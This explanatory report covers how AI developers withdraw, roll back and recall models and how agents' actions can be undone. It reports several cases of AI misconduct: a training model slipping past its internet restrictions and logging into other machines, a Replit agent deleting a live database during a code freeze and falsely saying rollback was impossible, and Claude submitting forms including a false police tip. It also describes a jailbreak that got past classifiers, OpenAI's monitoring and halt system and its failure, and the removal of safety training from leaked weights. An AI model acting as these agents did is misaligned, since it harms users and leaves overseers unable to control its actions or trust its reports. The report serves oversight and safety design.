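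All five corrections work only while the developer still controls access to the model.

### The order to suspend Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models, and within hours the restriction became a shutdown. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, and both used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous.

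Researchers at Amazon found a way past the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports.

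Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Older Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. O'Brien and colleagues had noted in 2023 that restricting groups of users depends on being able to identify their members, which is hardest when people reach a model through another company's product. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need nationality-based controls.

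On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved users, made up of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal, with a new classifier aimed at the technique that Amazon had reported.

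### Should one jailbreak lead to a recall?

Anthropic complied with the order but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. It had already said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks did not appear possible for any developer. Its alternative was to make most jailbreaks narrow and broad ones hard to find, and to detect and stop attacks quickly. To investigate attacks, it required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

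The plan depends on what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, such as some routine searches for bugs. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers therefore obtains answers that Anthropic would not have minded giving. A more serious jailbreak gives access to one harmful ability, and a "universal" one gives access to a class of them. Anthropic put Amazon's technique in the mildest group. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

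Anthropic said that the government's letter did not explain the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence by June 12. According to Bove, the administration acted because it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and bypass the safeguards against malicious use.

There is a reasonable case for acting on that fear. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. Outsiders had got past those safeguards by the third day. The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report may have been easy to find, but others might have obtained more with the same technique. Officials did not yet know the technique's limit, and they had to choose between interrupting a service they could later restore and risking attacks they could not reverse. They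 may also have tried a milder course, since Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

Some observers thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, it will find that "a government takes you at your word".

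But the terms of the order did not fit the fear of jailbreaks well. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a British security researcher. The jailbreak alone also makes it hard to explain why the order included Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and whose users were partners Anthropic had chosen. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He found it "cartoonish" either way, given the administration's willingness to sell advanced AI chips to China. The suspicion of an attack had some background, since the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models.

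A suspension of a few days, while experts established how far the technique went, seems defensible, but 18 days of controls are harder to defend. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, the public gained little from waiting for the new ones. If they were in fact dangerously weak, adding one classifier against one known technique was a small repair. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research, but it could have made those promises while Fable 5 was running.

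Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way of saying how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How much does it add to what people can already do with other tools?
2. For how many different offensive tasks does it work?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn into an attack?
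4. How easily can someone get hold of it?

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, based on the evidence Anthropic published. The second question is closer to what the two sides disagreed about, and a few easy examples aren't enough to answer it. With a shared scale, they would have known what to test on June 12, but they would still have needed a rule about who decides and what happens to the model during testing.

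### What came back on July 1

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, because the filter blocks a type of request without removing the ability from the model. The filter also does nothing about techniques that nobody has found yet. Filters usually have this weakness, but this one is only one of several safeguards. Anthropic also opened a program for researchers to report new jailbreaks, and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

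The repair made Fable 5 less useful for some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the return, some users complained that the model had become worse, refused basic biology questions and was more restricted in coding. The coding complaints fit what Anthropic said, since a programmer whose request triggers the classifier gets an answer from an older model. The biology complaints are harder to attribute to a cybersecurity classifier, and Fable 5 had restricted some biology questions since its launch. All of these complaints are users' impressions, so they can't show how much the model had changed.

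Other users objected to the price. Anthropic at first let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, after which they would have to pay for it separately. It later extended full access for paying subscribers through July 12.

### Stopping a model before release

A developer can also stop a model that the public has never used. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI restored limited internal access to a model it had paused after safety failures. The model could work for long periods, which had helped it disprove a conjecture in geometry but also gave it more chances to do things it shouldn't. OpenAI's tests before internal release had missed this behaviour.

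Before bringing the model back, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which it had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model detected that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines without a good reason. Replaying old failures is a sensible way to test a repair, but it gives little evidence about new kinds of failure. The same is true of Anthropic's 99% figure, which also concerns a known technique.

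OpenAI paused work on a larger scale in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the highest level of cyber risk on OpenAI's own scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

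The company introduced stricter monitoring at the same time. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the job. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because staff pause the job when they are unsure. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output.

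The arrangement failed the following month. On September 20, a model in training got past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing further adversarial testing.

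In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job needs permission to use a model. When a monitor or a staff member decides to stop a job, the system marks it as terminated, and the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the delay between the decision and the end of the model's output at no more than 35 seconds. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. If the control system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working again.

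That default suits a laboratory, where an unnecessary stop wastes time and money, but it would be a bad one for a hospital that relied on the model. The system does not cover OpenAI's public services, which have separate tools for taking a model down.

Detecting a problem and deciding to act can also take much longer than the 35-second switch. At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, a model answers about a million messages in 35 seconds and more than 100 million in an hour. If a public service followed the August timetable, with up to half an hour for the alert and another half hour for staff to investigate, nearly all the harm would occur before anyone used the switch. A faster switch would not shorten that delay. In September, the decision to stop should have been automatic, but it had no effect for hours.

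### What withdrawal costs

When a developer withdraws a model, customers lose the products they built on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could cause serious economic damage or even deaths. They recommend agreeing on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and writing the developer's right to withdraw a model into its contracts. A contract that guarantees customers a minimum uptime should make an exception for emergencies, or it will pressure the developer to bring back a dangerous model.

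Earlier withdrawals caused less disruption because few people depended on the models. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it had become abusive, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, but Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its customers could at least go back to Opus 4.8. O'Brien and colleagues fear that developers will become less willing to withdraw models as more products come to depend on them. This gives developers a reason to look for faults early, while few products depend on a model.

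Withdrawal also takes a model away from people who use it to prevent harm. Anthropic's partners had Mythos 5 for defensive work and lost access to it for two weeks, while anyone attacking their systems could keep using other tools. The new classifier causes the same problem on a smaller scale, because a request to find a flaw in code looks much the same whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it.

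Users can also move to a competitor. Tom's Hardware notes that while Fable 5 was offline, GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai, scored highest among available models on a test of long tasks. If customers switch to a model with weaker safeguards, a withdrawal meant to reduce misuse could increase it. A company may also hesitate to withdraw a model if it expects its rivals to keep selling theirs. This is why O'Brien and colleagues want developers and regulators to agree on common standards for corrections.

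A strict recall policy could discourage people from looking for faults, because some companies would prefer not to know about a bypass if every report of one got a product withdrawn. Amazon's researchers did what security researchers should do, and their report led to the loss of a product that other companies were using.

Withdrawing a model can also be a personal loss for users who don't see a newer model as a replacement. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Four months before the protests, the company had rolled back a GPT-4o update because it was too flattering, and few people asked for that version back. They had used the update for only days, but had used GPT-4o itself for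 more than a year.

### Answers, actions and copies

A rollback changes only the answers a model gives afterwards. When OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update, the answers from the previous four days were not changed, nor were the decisions people had made because of them. If an answer had encouraged someone to quit a job, restoring the old version would not undo the resignation. A developer could write to the people affected, as companies do after a data breach, but it would have to work out from its logs which conversations had gone wrong.

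Logs like those Anthropic requires for Fable 5 can allow some further repair. If a user obtained working exploit code through a jailbreak, Anthropic could find the account, see what the model wrote and warn whoever maintains the vulnerable software. This works only while the logs exist, and keeping them creates a risk that someone will steal the stored conversations or a court will order their release.

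Actions are usually harder to undo than answers, because they change systems that the developer does not control. OpenAI's halt system can block a job's next request, but it does not recall an email the agent has already sent or restore a file the agent has deleted. Whether anyone can reverse such an action depends on how the agent and the other system were built.

In the pathogen example, O'Brien and colleagues concede that containment has failed once the user has received the design and circulated it widely. Disabling the account still stops that user from getting more help, and repairing the model stops the next user from getting the same design, but neither removes the copies already in circulation.

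Copies of one model can force a company to withdraw another. In a second scenario from the same paper, the weights of a company's most powerful model leak, and people use that model to devise attacks on a competitor's filters. The competitor can't patch the holes fast enough, so it shuts down its own model. It eventually restores service after retraining its defences against the leaked model, which keeps running throughout.

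## How can an AI agent be designed so that a mistaken disclosure can be reversed?

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it act on other systems, for instance by sending email, sharing files or filling in web forms. It can disclose something by mistake without a person seeing the message first. No design can make the recipient forget what they read, so designers have to intervene earlier. They can delay delivery, keep control of the copy the recipient gets, or limit what the agent can send and to whom.

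### Snapshots and compensating actions

Programmers have two main ways to undo what software has done. They can restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the system from before the mistake. If the change is in someone else's system, they can run a compensating action, a step that offsets the first, such as a refund for a mistaken charge. In the "saga pattern", which dates from 1987, a programmer splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the program compensates for the third, the second and the first, in that order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this to AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the job, and STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse.

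*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal to let agents act first and have people check afterwards, on the grounds that people can often judge an action more easily once they see its result. They could then reverse a bad action, and "damage confinement" would limit in advance the harm from any action that couldn't be reversed. This approach suits file edits better than emails, because the recipient may read an email before the user checks it.

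Compensation also works better for false information than for secrets. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message that follows an erroneous notification. If an agent announced the wrong time for a meeting, a correction repairs nearly all the damage. If it revealed one client's prices to another, the second client still knows them after being asked to ignore them. As *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts it, "An email sent cannot be unsent." *Task-State Governance* therefore recommends that the undo screen mark the steps it can't reverse, so that users don't rely on a false promise of reversal.

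*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. A disclosure to an outsider always fails the third condition, however good the backup.

Restoring a snapshot can erase later work even when the change stayed private. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, added a later edit to a different paragraph, and then undid the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, restoring the whole file erased the later edit, while a merge that removed only the agent's change preserved it. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

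A developer can also roll back the agent itself by cutting recent events out of its context, the text it works from. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that this is always possible, but that the agent's effects on the world are only partly reversible. Rolling back only the context could make matters worse, because an agent with no record of having sent an email may send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

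### The Replit database

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database while the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it. Tom's Hardware reports that the database held thousands of entries and that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. The agent then told him a rollback was impossible.

That was wrong. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reported that he had recovered the data manually, while SFist (2025) reported that Replit confirmed the data was restored from backup. All three accounts describe the data as recovered, but they don't establish that every entry came back. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, warned that a rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits and database changes.

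Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which would have prevented the deletion, and by improving its rollback system. Lemkin could easily have given up after the agent's answer, so a recovery plan shouldn't depend on the agent's account of what it can undo.

The data was restored because a usable copy still existed. If the agent had instead emailed the database to a stranger, a backup would not have helped, because Lemkin would still have had the data and the stranger would have had a copy too.

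### Drafts and delayed sending

The most complete repair is to cancel a message before it leaves. To make this possible, an agent can prepare a draft for a person to send, or the mail system can hold every outgoing message for a fixed time. Deleting the message at that stage reverses the whole mistake because nobody outside has the information yet.

An agent may not follow an instruction to stop before sending or submitting information, so the software has to enforce the stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude. In one test, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude several times submitted the form because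 it expected another confirmation page. An agent can't make that mistake with email if its account lets it save drafts but not send them.

A hold is useful only if someone checks the message before the hold ends. If an agent works overnight and its user looks at the outbox in the morning, a ten-minute hold will end before the user sees the message. An automatic check could run during the hold instead, for example by comparing the recipient's address with the company named in the contract.

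The agent also needs to know how long it has to reverse an action. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services return an "undo context" with each action, stating whether the caller can reverse it and by when. If one service calls several others, it passes on the earliest deadline. If an agent could cancel an email for ten minutes and a calendar invitation for two, it would have two minutes to reverse both.

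### Revocable links and withdrawable keys

An agent can send a link to a file instead of attaching it. The file stays on the sender's server, and disabling the link stops anyone from opening it again. As with shared chatbot conversations, this doesn't delete copies that someone has already saved, and it doesn't retract the text of the email. A link that opens only for a named account is safer than one that opens for anyone, since the recipient can't expose the file just by forwarding the message.

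Encryption can extend this control to copies outside the sender's server. The sender distributes an encrypted file, and the recipient's program fetches the key from a server each time it opens the file. If the sender withdraws the key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including forwarded copies and backups. But someone who has already opened the file may have saved a readable version, and a badly designed program may have kept the key. The recipient also needs compatible software, and if the sender loses the key, they can't read those copies either. Emailing a password with the file doesn't give the sender this control, because they can't withdraw a password the recipient already has.

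### Narrow credentials and approved recipients

An agent's credentials determine which files it can reach. Suppose an assistant gets a token, a temporary digital pass, that opens one client's folder for 15 minutes. The assistant can't attach another client's contract, and if it accidentally pastes the token into an email, the token soon stops working. This damage confinement doesn't recover anything, and a program can copy an entire folder well within 15 minutes. The limit also fails if the agent can get other credentials. Another behaviour on Anthropic's list was Claude working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee.

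Designers can limit recipients as well. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that tracks whether an agent has read any data in the current session. Once it has, the guard treats any action that could send data out as irreversible and asks a person to approve it unless all the destinations are on an approved list.

The researchers tested the guard on records of 2,158 earlier runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without running the model again. In 29 of the runs, an attacker's planted instructions had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The guard would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule that asked before any change would have paused 18. The guard would have caught the other 11 only because it counts a visit to a web page as a possible disclosure, which is reasonable because an agent can leak data in the address it requests. But 29 selected cases from one model are not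 enough to establish how often the guard would work elsewhere.

A list of approved recipients stops an assistant from messaging strangers, but it would not stop the assistant from sending a contract to the wrong client, because both clients would be on the list. To prevent that, the system has to link each file to the people entitled to see it.

### A contract sent to the wrong client

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a draft contract to a client called Northgate, and at 10:00 the assistant emails it as an attachment to another client, Northfield. If the mail system sends messages immediately, Northfield has the contract within seconds, and a user who notices the mistake at 10:06 can only ask Northfield to delete it. If the mail system holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, the user can still cancel the email, and Northfield never learns that it existed.

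If the user doesn't notice the mistake until 10:40, the hold has ended, but a link still allows the user to block access to the file. If the access log shows that nobody opened the file, the contract's terms are still secret, although the email may have revealed that Northgate is negotiating. If someone at Northfield opened the file at 10:20, disabling the link only prevents further reading.

The value of each measure depends on how quickly users notice the mistake and how quickly recipients open the file. As an example with invented rates, suppose there are 100 such mistakes. Users notice 30 within ten minutes of the assistant sending the file, notice another 40 later that day, and never notice the last 30. By the time users notice, recipients have opened one in ten of the links in the first group and half of those in the second. They eventually open all the rest.

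| Design | Contracts the sender can keep from the wrong client | The same, if recipients open everything at once |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment, no hold | 0 | 0 |
| Attachment, ten-minute hold | 30 | 30 |
| Link, no hold | 47 | 0 |
| Link, ten-minute hold | 50 | 30 |

The link without a hold saves 27 of the 30 contracts where users notice the mistake early and 20 of the 40 where they notice it later. Adding a hold saves only three more when people read the mail. But when the recipient's own agent opens every file on arrival, the link saves no contracts without a hold. No combination saves the 30 contracts where users never notice the mistake.

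A hold also slows communication. If two companies' agents settle a schedule in 12 emails and each email waits ten minutes, the holds add two hours. A designer could hold only messages that include files or go to people outside the company, but then could not cancel the others.

### Approval before irreversible actions

The usual safeguard for actions that nobody can undo is to have a person approve them first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* requires explicit authorisation for any action that has no compensating step. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from those with no effect on other systems to irreversible ones, and recommend that an agent never take an irreversible action on its own.

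This guard would require approval too often. In Waghmare and Sufi's records, it would have required approval 1,904 times during 1,209 harmless runs, or nearly 1.6 times per run. Agents had originally completed the task in 770 of those runs, and only 119 of these would have needed no approval. At that rate, a company whose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day would face about 1,575 requests a day. If a reviewer spent 20 seconds on each, the reviews would take almost nine hours, nearly all of it spent approving harmless actions.

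Reviewers in that position are likely to start approving without reading, which is called approval fatigue. Such approvals take time and prevent nothing. A rule that asked only about the most serious actions cut the requests to 1,087, but it would have paused just 9 of the 29 successful attacks. Making more actions reversible should help, but saving a copy of each file before the agent added to it removed only one of the 1,904 requests. The harmless runs contained very few such file changes, so an agent that mostly edits documents would probably benefit more.

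It is also hard to agree on what counts as irreversible. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The final ratings matched the project's draft classification for only 75 tools and put 67 of the other 73 in a less reversible class. Some of the differences came from whether to count the chance that an outsider might see a change. The answer determines whether the change involves a disclosure, so a company has to settle this before choosing which actions need approval.

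### Logs and lost confirmations

After a mistake, the sender needs to know who received the file, when they opened it and whether they passed it on. If the file was shared as a link, an access log can show the first two, but usually not the third. The log doesn't reverse the disclosure by itself, but it gives the sender a list of people to contact.

An agent's own record may be wrong even about whether a message was sent. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on actions that succeed but whose confirmation never arrives. It used paired runs of 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer, with and without this fault. Two small open-weight models succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. When a normal run had succeeded, the models recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the matching runs. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53% of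 trials.

The best remedy was outside the model, and it was to give each request an identifier so that the server could recognise and ignore a repeat. In a test with two commercial models, the recovery rate was 33% when only some servers used the identifiers and 97% when all of them did. However, in four tasks where a fault interrupted a change with several parts, repeating the request never led to recovery, with or without identifiers. Checking the server's state first worked 26% of the time, and all of those successes came from one task.

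Sah and colleagues did not test recalling a disclosure, but lost confirmations also affect recall. If the confirmation for a sent email is lost, an agent might treat the email as failed and send the contract again as an attachment. Disabling the original link would then achieve little. A log on the mail server is therefore more reliable evidence of what was sent than the agent's report.

### A false tip to the police

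On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in the form on a police site as a person who might have information, and Novaknown reports that the message described seeing someone near a real street named on the page. The test instructions reportedly barred "anything destructive" but did not rule out submitting forms.

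The tip was fairly easy to correct because it was false information rather than a leaked secret. One message to the police could have withdrawn it the same night. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28 and told the police on October 7. The correction came 81 days after the tip and nine days after Anthropic discovered it.

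During that time, detectives could have spent hours on an invented sighting or questioned an innocent person, and a later correction would not have restored the lost time or the person's reputation. The damage was small because a filter marked the tip as spam and it never reached the unit that vets tips. But the police did not find the tip themselves, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

A ten-minute hold would have made no difference, because nobody was checking the messages. Anthropic had a record of what the model did, but a record limits the damage only if someone reads it soon. The company has since added a validation step for future tests. It has also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

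## Can leaked or published model weights be recalled?

Nobody has a reliable way to recall model weights once strangers have copied them. A developer can ask websites to stop offering the file and can sometimes sue whoever leaked it, but every copy keeps working without the developer's permission or knowledge. How much this matters depends on what the model can do, which safeguards are part of the file, and whether people could already get a similar model.

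### Why a copy is enough

To answer a prompt, a program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed series of calculations, and turns the result back into text. Anyone can download such programs for free. Published weights come with a description of the calculations. A thief who had only the weights could probably work out much of that description from how the file arranges the weights.

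Anyone who wants to copy and run the weights also needs hardware. A model with a trillion weights, at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in a little over an hour. Running it takes a server with several specialised chips, which companies rent out by the hour. The large expense is training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field.

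A developer that hosts its model can read the logs, filter prompts and answers, close an account or roll the model back only because every request passes through its own computers. When someone runs a copy elsewhere, the developer receives no requests and loses all four controls. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o but could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Developers sometimes include filters with the weights, but users can switch the filters off.

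The developer of an open-weight model can still do a little after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads slows the spread, and that releasing a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that an update helps only if users choose to install it. Most ordinary users may do so, but people who want the model for its faults have no reason to switch.

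### LLaMA and Claude Code

The best-known leak of model weights followed Meta's announcement of LLaMA in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted them as a torrent. Torrents have no central server to shut down, because everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried copies, but the model kept circulating. In July, Meta published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

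The best-documented attempt by an AI company to recall a file involved source code, not weights. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its programming agent, and accidentally included a 59.8-megabyte file from which anyone could recover the original code. (The size is from *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, a PCMag article reposted by APH Networks.) The security company Trend Micro traces the error to the list of files to exclude from the release, which omitted source maps. Source maps link a finished program to its original code, and Anthropic's build tool made them by default.

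The file exposed about 512,000 lines of code. It contained no weights, customer data or credentials, but it did include Claude Code's harness, the software that gives the model instructions for using other programs and sets some of its limits. Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

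Within hours, people had copied the code to thousands of repositories, or project pages, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the release and sent copyright takedown notices. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate, and Anthropic then narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, which are copies that GitHub links to the original.

The leaked code remained available. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a personal blog post, describes copies on decentralised platforms that ignore takedown notices. It also describes how a developer, Sigrid Jin, rewrote the core of the program. A rewrite is harder to remove than a copy because copyright protects the wording of code but not the ideas in it.

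A developer that planned to recall its weights with copyright notices might also find that it had no copyright to enforce. US copyright covers only human authorship, and by the summer Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with Claude Code, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Copyright in weights is similarly doubtful, since a training program computes them.

Weights might, however, be easier to contain than source code because their files are larger. The hypothetical 500-gigabyte model is more than 8,000 times the size of the Claude Code file, so fewer people would keep a copy and fewer sites would host one for free. But LLaMA's files totalled more than 200 gigabytes, and people still shared them by torrent. Weights also change whenever someone trains the model further, so a search for the exact file misses altered copies. Researchers are developing ways to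 recognise models derived from an earlier one. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though a careful offender can evade it. They help investigators trace a copy but don't enable anyone to delete it.

### How long do safeguards last in a downloaded model?

If nobody can recall the file, the developer's only remaining control is the safeguards built into the model. Most models learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and further training can reverse this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises several experiments in which it did. In one, researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. In another, training on harmless data weakened the safeguards, so a well-meaning user can damage them by accident.

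Developers of tougher safeguards have tended to overestimate how much hostile training they can survive. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that research on new defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best of them held for only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. *TamperBench* also tested existing defences against the same set of attacks and found that those added after the main training largely failed.

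The most durable safeguard so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a small AI classifier to check some of these documents and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers tested the models with harmless questions whose answers indicate knowledge of the field.

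The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added afterwards. This is probably because the usual safeguards suppress knowledge the model still has, as machine unlearning often does, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

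However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user or a search tool supplied it, and none of the defences in the study withstood a combination of attacks. Filtering therefore does more to stop people who don't have the material than people who do. Casper and colleagues also report that another team filtered the data for gpt-oss and found the filtering ineffective. They think filtering works best for whole fields of science and poorly for general behaviours, such as agreeing to harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

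It is also unclear how well these results apply to the largest models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which filtering removed more of the unwanted ability as language models grew, but the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion weights. Even the *Deep Ignorance* models are less than 1% of the size of a trillion-weight model.

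A developer may also want to publish a model without a dangerous ability while keeping that ability available to approved users. With data filtering, each version needs its own training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to get both versions from one run by controlling which weights learn from which data. The developer could then remove the weights that learned the dangerous subject before publishing the model. In tests, the reduced model performed much like one trained on filtered data. This method helps with a deliberate release but not with a leak of the complete model, which would include the dangerous ability.

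A leaked commercial model could be less safe than one that a careful developer chose to publish. Someone who copied the weights of Fable 5, for example, would get the model without the classifiers that ran alongside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that stolen weights pose much the same risks as published ones, but potentially without any of the mitigations.

### Leaks through a model's answers

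A competitor can use distillation to copy part of a hosted model's ability from its answers, without obtaining the weights. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies said the companies had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used 18 models, including Fable 5.

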